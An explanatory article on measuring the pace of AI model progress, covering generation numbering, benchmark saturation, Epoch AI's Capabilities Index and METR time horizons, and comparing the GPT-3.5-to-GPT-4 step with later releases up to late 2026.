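# How fast AI models improve from one generation to the next, and how to tell whether progress is accelerating

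## What a model generation is, and the difference between level, rate and acceleration

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which new AI models improve on the ones before them. Researchers track it by giving successive models the same tests and comparing the scores. The subject drew wide attention when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Developers have since moved to smaller and far more frequent releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three big American developers, all released new top models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

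People who follow the field disagree about how much progress this stream of releases adds up to. Many small steps can produce more progress in a year than one large step, or less. The answer can also depend on which test is used, which earlier years serve as the comparison, and whether unreleased models count. This matters because many forecasts of when AI systems could do a junior professional's work extend a measured rate of progress into the future.

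### How developers build a model

A large language model is a computer program with billions of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers set the parameters in two stages, pretraining and post-training.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of writing and code, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to follow an argument, since these help with prediction. The usual measure of its error is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and with natural logarithms it equals *e* raised to the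 power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. He thinks the field's other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

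A model fresh from pretraining, known as a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers make it useful by training it further on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training procedure shifts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an ordinary program. Programs are the cheapest and most consistent graders, so RL works most easily on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass tests.

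Reasoning models are created through post-training. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems strengthens the kinds of steps that lead to right answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary model V3 and released the two less than a month apart, so comparing them isolates the effect of the extra training unusually well. The research organisation Epoch AI scores both on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single estimate for each model. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. This 6.6-point gain from post-training alone is about as large as the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for progress among the best non-reasoning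 models.

The extra steps take computing time whenever someone uses the model. Many developers let users choose how much to use, so a score describes a model at a particular setting. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon has four levels of thinking, and that the score of 61 Google cites for it on another combined index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, is for the highest level.

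### Why version numbers are not units of progress

A generation is a developer's major numbered model, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5. The developer chooses the number, and no outside standard sets how much better a model must be to get the next one, so the numbers track capability only loosely. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5.1, released three months later, at 149.6, which is no measurable gain. It scored GPT-5.5 Pro, also numbered as a GPT-5 model, at 161.7.

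OpenAI's own usage varies. Its *Release* page lists GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol one week later. *The demand for frontier intelligence* treats GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 as three new model families within a year, while *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* reserves "a new generation of intelligence" for GPT-6 Astra, the largest of its family. Models in the same family can also differ quite a lot in ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day, and their ECI scores run from 161.1 down to 156.2.

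Other developers name and release models differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Google released four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks and had replaced one of them, Argon, by the end of that period.

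A new version number can also reflect a lower price as much as higher ability. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, an experienced user, found the model intelligent but thought that it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness".

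### Benchmarks, the frontier and saturation

Anyone comparing models therefore has to rely on their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the best score any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date, so it can rise or stay the same but never fall.

Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning the best models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. That ceiling is often below 100%. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of its questions have errors in the official answers. A flawless model would therefore be expected to score about 94%. Gains near the top are also hard to judge from percentages. A rise from 90% to 95% looks small beside one from 40% to 60%, but it halves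 the number of mistakes.

Models can saturate a test quickly. When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues note that leading models had passed the experts within roughly a year. Because a single test may cover too short a period to show whether progress has sped up, measures such as the ECI and the time horizon are designed to cover longer periods. The evaluation organisation METR defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

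### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose a developer releases one model every January, and five successive models score 20, 26, 32, 44 and 56 on a scale with no ceiling. The level is the score, now 56. The rate is the gain per year, which runs 6, 6, 12, 12. Acceleration is a rise in the rate, which happens here only once, when the yearly gain goes from 6 to 12. In the final year the level is the highest yet and the rate is twice what it was at the start, but there is no acceleration, because the gain was also 12 the year before.

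The rate of progress depends on the time between releases as well as the scores. If the developer had split the last gain of 12 into two releases six months apart, each jump would have been half as big, but the yearly rate would have been the same. Jumps should be smaller when releases come more often, so smaller jumps alone don't indicate a slowdown.

It isn't safe to calculate a rate from two neighbouring models. On Epoch AI's figures, the frontier rose 3.2 points in the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 24 points a year. It then rose 0.8 points in the next seven weeks, to Claude Fable 5, or about 6 points a year. Each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so neither rate is reliable. Epoch AI instead fits a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and gets 14 points a year.

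### Linear and logarithmic axes

Some quantities grow by multiplication, and the time horizon is one of them. If a horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives

log₂ *h*(*t*) = log₂ *h*₀ + *t*/*D*.

The right-hand side is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*D*. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards stands for one doubling, a constant doubling time is a straight line. Two invented series show the difference this makes:

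| Month | Steady series, hours | Doublings so far | Accelerating series, hours | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 6 |

The steady series gains 1 hour in the first half-year and 8 hours in the last. On a linear axis it bends sharply upwards, and measured in hours it is speeding up. On the logarithmic axis it climbs one doubling per half-year throughout, so it is exponential and, in that sense, not accelerating. In the accelerating series, the doubling time drops from six months to three after the first year. A steeper line on a logarithmic axis always means a shorter doubling time, because the slope is 1/*D*.

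When people say that time horizons are accelerating, they usually mean it in the logarithmic sense. Margondai and colleagues give METR's best-known result as a doubling about every seven months since 2019, "with possible acceleration in 2024". A fixed doubling time of seven months is exponential growth at a constant rate. Acceleration in 2024 would mean that the doubling time itself had shortened, which requires separate evidence.

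### Three questions that people confuse

The size of the latest jump is the difference between two levels, regardless of how long it took. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). He may well have been right, but a large jump after a long wait can be part of a slow trend.

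Whether the yearly rate has risen depends on the base period, the earlier stretch of time used for comparison. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024 is more than double the 6 points a year of the non-reasoning models that led from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But the first half of 2026 looks close to that 14-point trend. The frontier gained 7.4 points in the six months from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 a year.

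Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the scale used. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two line segments to these figures and finds a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as steep. At the earlier rate, log-perplexity would fall by about 0.06 in the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At the later rate, the same fall would take under five months. OpenAI's measure therefore shows a sharp acceleration in early 2026, while the ECI shows none, at least up to June. The two can differ because OpenAI's figures describe one company's base models on one kind of text, while the ECI compares finished products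 from many developers, post-training included.

A fitted line alone can't establish whether the rate will stay higher. Epoch AI extends its trend to 1 January 2027, when it reaches 170 points, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next model on the frontier. That interval accounts for errors in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line, but it assumes that the line stays straight. To judge whether the higher rate will last, we need to know what is causing it and whether those causes can continue.

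### The main releases up to December 2026

Dates up to July 2026 come from Epoch AI's data, except the date for GPT-3.5, which is ChatGPT's launch date. For Gemini 4 Argon, Free Press Journal gives 1 October, but other reports put the announcement a day earlier.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
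| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | OpenAI |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
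| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | OpenAI |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google |
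| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Sol | OpenAI |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google |

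## The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 compared with the smaller steps since

The scores OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 still shape what people expect from a new generation. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. On HumanEval, which automatically tests short programs written by the model, the score rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. GPT-4 therefore made fewer than half as many mistakes on MMLU and about a third fewer on HumanEval.

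The gain varied a lot from test to test. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on several of the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take for college credit. People who compared the two models' answers preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of prompts.

Users probably remember how much more useful GPT-4 was than GPT-3.5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes GPT-3.5 as a proof of concept that was good for little else. Companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley then built GPT-4 into their products. A fairly modest rise in score can be enough to turn a proof of concept into something companies can use, but that change can happen only once.

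MMLU and HumanEval don't help in judging whether later steps were as big, because top models now score close to the maximum on both. GPT-4 gained 16.4 points on MMLU, which left only about 8 points below the realistic ceiling of 94%, so no later model could have repeated the gain, however much better it was. Epoch AI points out that by the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU and its o4-mini 99% on HumanEval.

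### The bar exam

GPT-4's most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. The exam is half multiple choice and half essays, and is scored out of 400. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th percentile of test-takers, and GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th.

The multiple-choice half of the bar exam is better documented. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, tested text-davinci-003, one of several models called GPT-3.5. It got 50.3% of the questions right, where guessing would give 25%. Katz and colleagues later measured 75.7% for GPT-4, which cut the share of wrong answers by about half. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, independently repeated their test with 50 trials and got 75.6%.

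The percentile is much less reliable. Martínez traced the 90th-percentile figure to a conversion chart for the February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below test-takers overall. He recalculated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups. For two of them, he had to estimate the spread of scores from published averages and pass rates, assuming a normal distribution.

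| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All July test-takers | 1st percentile | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 2nd | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 0th | 45th | 15th |

(His abstract gives 48th rather than 45th for those who passed.) He also doubts the essay score, because the graders were lawyers on the research team, who worked without the official rubric or the blind calibration that real examiners go through. The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He seems to have the better case on the comparison group, since February candidates don't represent lawyers in general well.

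Even so, GPT-4 rose 60 percentile points among first-time candidates. That is a huge step, but percentiles exaggerate gains near the middle of the range. By Martínez's conversion, raising a score from 270 to 300 moves a first-time candidate up 33 percentile points, while raising it from 330 to 360 adds 10. GPT-4's score also depends on how researchers ask the questions. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with a bare instruction and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored prompt, which is the difference between the 64th and the 87th percentile among first-time candidates.

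The bar exam was also OpenAI's most flattering comparison. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 on that exam, 40 higher on the law-school admission test, 36 higher on the verbal part of the GRE (an exam for graduate-school applicants) and no higher on the GRE's writing part. Most later releases will look like small steps if the bar exam gain is the standard.

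### Steps per year on the ECI

Unlike MMLU, the ECI covers the whole period, so it allows a comparison of the steps. Epoch AI scores GPT-3.5 at 118.6, GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores and the release dates.

| Step | Period | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | March 2022 to March 2023 | 7.2 | 7 |
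| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 24.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 to September 2026 | 17 | 16 |

On this scale, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is both the smallest and the slowest. GPT-5 gained more than three times as much over GPT-4, though it came 29 months later.

Most of that gain came from releases that few people would call leaps. After GPT-4, ten releases up to and including GPT-5 raised the record, by an average of 2.4 points each. The scores below are from a later edition of the index, in which GPT-4 scores 126.2.

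| Date | New record-holder | ECI | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 |
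| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, come closest to matching the GPT-4 step. Together they added 12.7 points in the six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than the 7.2 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither had a new GPT number, which may be part of why the public remembers them less well.

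The list also shows that, of the yearly rates of 7, 10 and 16 points, the 10 is an average of two very different periods. For almost a year after GPT-4, the record moved by less than a point. Then, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, it rose 23.5 points in a little over 17 months, or about 16 a year, the same rate as from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. On these figures, the pace picked up at some point in 2024, while GPT-4 was still OpenAI's newest numbered generation, and has been roughly constant since, rather than accelerating steadily.

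### Where the count for GPT-3.5 starts

The figure of 7 points a year for the first step depends on which release date is used for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI dates its GPT-3.5 entry to 15 March 2022, but most people first used the model through ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, 104 days before GPT-4. Measured from ChatGPT's launch, the same 7.2-point gain works out at about 25 points a year, three and a half times as fast, which makes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 the fastest of the three instead of the slowest.

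The later date matches what users experienced, since someone who tried ChatGPT in its first week and GPT-4 on its release day saw the whole gain within four months. But it is a poor basis for calculating a rate of progress, because the 7.2-point gain is measured from the score of the March 2022 model, and ChatGPT launched in November with a different model. If the November model was better than the March one, part of the gain came before ChatGPT launched.

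The score itself is also uncertain. Epoch AI's intervals for GPT-3.5 (104.3 to 122.2) and GPT-4 (114.6 to 132.7) overlap. GPT-3.5's interval extends about 14 points below the estimate but less than 4 above it, which leaves more room for the true step to be larger than 7.2 than smaller.

Related models give some idea of how much. Epoch AI has scored three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released after GPT-4, at 113.0, 118.2 and 114.3. GPT-4 scores 8 to 13 points higher. At 13 points a year, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have been faster than the average from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The ECI evidence that GPT-4 was a slow step is therefore weak, but it doesn't suggest that the step was larger than all the later ones combined.

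### The time horizon gives the opposite order

METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, rose more from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the reverse of the order on the ECI. On its original set of tasks, METR put the horizon at about 0.6 minutes for GPT-3.5, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5. The two scales can disagree because the ECI pools many kinds of test, while METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and research.

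Those figures imply that progress by this measure was slower after GPT-4 than before it. The horizon first grew from 0.6 to 5.4 minutes in 12 months, a factor of 9, or about 3.2 doublings. That is one doubling every 3.8 months. It then grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes in 29 months, a factor of about 26, or 4.7 doublings, which is one doubling every 6.2 months.

The difference almost disappeared when METR revised its tasks in January 2026, enlarging the set from 170 to 228 and more than doubling the number that take people eight hours or longer. GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, which gives a doubling every 4.9 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR did not run GPT-3.5 again, because the model would have needed significant changes to the software that lets it use tools. Using its old figure of 0.6 minutes gives a doubling every 4.7 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

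| Scale | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, points per year | 7 | 10 |
| Time horizon, original tasks, doubling time | 3.8 months | 6.2 months |
| Time horizon, revised tasks, doubling time | 4.7 months | 4.9 months |

Much of the difficulty in this comparison comes from GPT-4, which is the end of one step and the start of the next. If its score is too high, the step up to it looks too fast and the step after it looks too slow. METR's original interval for GPT-4 was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. At 2.5 minutes, the doubling time would be 5.8 months for the step up to GPT-4 and 5.0 months for the step after it, so the later step would become the faster one even if the other two models' scores stayed the same.

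The difference also disappears if the comparison starts from an earlier model. Epoch AI found that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3, released in mid-2020, to GPT-4, and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first step took about 33 months and the second 29, so the time horizon doubled roughly every six months in both. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains both times on benchmarks that were prominent in each period and that the older model had struggled with, though it acknowledges that this way of choosing benchmarks is subjective.

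### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Given these numbers, the reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a little surprising. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a launch-day article, described a shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains" across the industry. It noted that many people had expected GPT-5 a year earlier. OpenAI had instead released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, apparently judging that none of them deserved the name GPT-5. The long wait raised expectations, but the interim releases had already delivered most of the improvement by the time GPT-5 arrived.

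The launch also went badly. GPT-5 was a set of models with a router that chose which one answered each request. OpenAI made it the only choice in ChatGPT without warning, and the router failed almost at once, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts. The company then gave paying users their older models back. Some of the early complaints were therefore about a malfunctioning product and are weak evidence of how capable the model was.

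Another, more substantial reason was that GPT-5 did not stand out from its competitors. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford reviewed the independent results and found the model about level with Google's and xAI's best models on graduate-level science questions. It did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it improved only in line with the existing trend.

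GPT-4 had faced much less competition. The best earlier model from another developer in Epoch AI's table is Google's unreleased PaLM, 11 points behind GPT-4, whereas GPT-5 led its best rival, Grok 4, by about 3 points. GPT-4 kept the top ECI score for roughly a year, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* puts the flagships that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 level on the index. When several developers keep overtaking each other, any single release is unlikely to be far ahead of what users already have, even if the best models are improving quickly.

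How big an improvement GPT-5 seemed also depended on which model a person had been using. On Epoch AI's later scores, it was 24 points above GPT-4 and about 21 above GPT-4o, but only 3 above o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. People who already paid for o3 and used it every day had little reason to be impressed, while those who had never used a reasoning model got most of two years' progress at once. Wildeford makes much the same point in his subtitle, "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people".

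Obsolete rejects the idea that GPT-5 showed AI progress hitting a wall, and attributes that reading to people's expectations. The ECI supports Obsolete on the overall pace of progress. The critics were right that GPT-5 was a small advance on the models just before it, but by then small advances were arriving every couple of months, and those before GPT-5 accounted for most of the improvement since GPT-4.

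### Four OpenAI models on the same business questions

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by giving several generations of models the same new test. The test has 615 questions drawn from 238 business-school cases, each of which describes a situation at a real or fictional firm and calls for an analysis or a recommendation. For example, the models had to value a carmaker at its stock-market launch and advise on whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but uncooperative doctor. An AI model graded the answers against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. As a check, three trained annotators graded a subset without seeing the automatic scores.

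Over about two years, average coverage of the checklist rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The share of questions on which the model covered every item rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4. This share increased more on non-numerical questions (36 points) than on numerical ones (30 points).

These steps differ in relative size from the steps in the ECI. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, the index rose 10 to 12 points, depending on the version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the business score rose 16.8. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the index rose 12.5 points, the largest of its three steps, but the business score rose only 4.2. A manager who used the models for this kind of analysis would have noticed a bigger improvement with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-5, even though the release of GPT-4.1 got little attention.

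Patel and colleagues attribute the small gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to scores already being close to the ceiling. That is plausible for the average score, since even picking the best of three leading models' answers to each question gives only 92.8%. It is less convincing for the share of answers that cover every item on the checklist. GPT-5 missed at least one item on more than half of the questions, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement, yet GPT-5.4 gained just 1.1 points. However, a checklist based on one instructor's solution may include points that a good answer could reasonably leave out, so the real ceiling for complete answers may be well below 100%.

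A later result suggests that the ceiling is only part of the explanation. After the main study, Patel and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5, which is about 10 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the ECI. The two scored almost the same on the business questions, at 88.0% and 88.4%. Fable 5 gave complete answers to 50.9% of the questions, and Sonnet 4.6 to 49.6%. Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 mainly for software engineering, and Patel and colleagues tentatively conclude that training a model for software engineering does not necessarily make it better at answering business questions.

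## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Benchmarks that are too hard, like saturated ones, don't separate models well, because two models that both score 0% may still differ greatly in ability. Models now pass through the useful range between these extremes quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Better design can't fully solve this. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the trade-off with a test of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models near that level but not between models far from it. Spreading the questions from easy to very hard covers more models but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

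FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, was saturated about 14 months after its launch. The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%. In September, QbitAI reports, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

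Steady progress can produce the apparent leap in those scores. On a test with a minimum and maximum score, a series of models that improves at a constant rate gains points slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

The ECI combines benchmarks of different difficulty, so it covers a longer period than any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers at Google DeepMind. It uses ideas from item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

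Each model has one number for its ability, *C*. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of ability minus difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change as ability moves above or below that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a shallow slope, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a steep one.

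| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at distinguishing between two models with capability scores near 145, but it saturates sooner and covers a much narrower range.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not automatically favor newer models.

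### How two benchmarks connect through a third

Suppose there are three benchmarks, Easy, Middle and Hard, each with a slope of 0.1. On that slope, a score of 73% puts a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 88% puts it 20 points above. Scores of 27% and 12% put it 10 and 20 points below. Four invented models have taken some of the tests:

| Model | Easy | Middle | Hard | Ability |
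|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | – | – | 100 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | – | 120 |
| R | – | 73% | 12% | 140 |
| S | – | – | 50% | 160 |

No model has taken both Easy and Hard, but the Middle test connects them. If we set the difficulty of Easy at 100, P's ability is 100 because it scored 50%, and Q's is 120 because it scored 88%. Q is 10 points below the difficulty of Middle, so Middle is at 130. R is 10 points above Middle, at 140, and 20 points below Hard, so Hard is at 160. S scored 50% on Hard, so its ability is also 160. S is therefore 60 points above P, even though they never took the same test.

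An error in one score carries through the rest of the chain. If R had scored 18% on Hard instead of 12%, Hard's difficulty would come out at 155, and S would lose 5 points even though its own result hadn't changed. A change of six percentage points near the middle of the curve, from 50% to 56%, would have moved the estimate by only about 2.4 points. Links that depend on very low or very high scores are therefore less reliable.

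The real data has many more links but is also patchy. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks in the index as 41.

### Anchors, intervals and revised scores

Setting Easy at 100 was arbitrary. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI has to fix two values to define the scale, so it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models' scores, and the models were released about 14 months apart.

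The scale in the original paper was anchored to an old benchmark, WinoGrande, whose difficulty was set to 0 and slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4 scored 1.60. Because the zero point depends on the choice of anchor, only differences between scores can be meaningful, not their ratios. A model at 150 is not 50% more capable than a model at 100.

Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model, and reports the middle 90% of that range. Epoch AI fixed the two anchors, so they have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. The intervals below come from the 1 September 2026 edition, which used an older method that refits the index to many random resamples of the data.

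| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6–71.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

Early models are hard to place because few people have run them on recent benchmarks, where most would score near zero anyway. Their position depends on a handful of older tests. For many of those tests, Epoch AI uses scores reported by developers, who don't all run a test the same way. The interval widens again for the newest models, presumably because they are further from the anchors and few tests are still hard for them. The scores are therefore least certain at the start and end of the period, which makes acceleration harder to measure.

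Scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that all results are fitted jointly, so a new result can change the scores of models whose own results haven't changed. Adding benchmarks has the same effect, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more for the index in July. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all their scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve. The estimate should improve once models start getting the questions right. Comparing one model's score from an old edition with another's from a new one is therefore not a reliable way to measure progress.

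### What is a point worth?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also says that the slope of a trend means nothing by itself, but that a change in slope shows progress getting faster or slower.

The formula does give the points a meaning of a sort. Rearranged, it becomes

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

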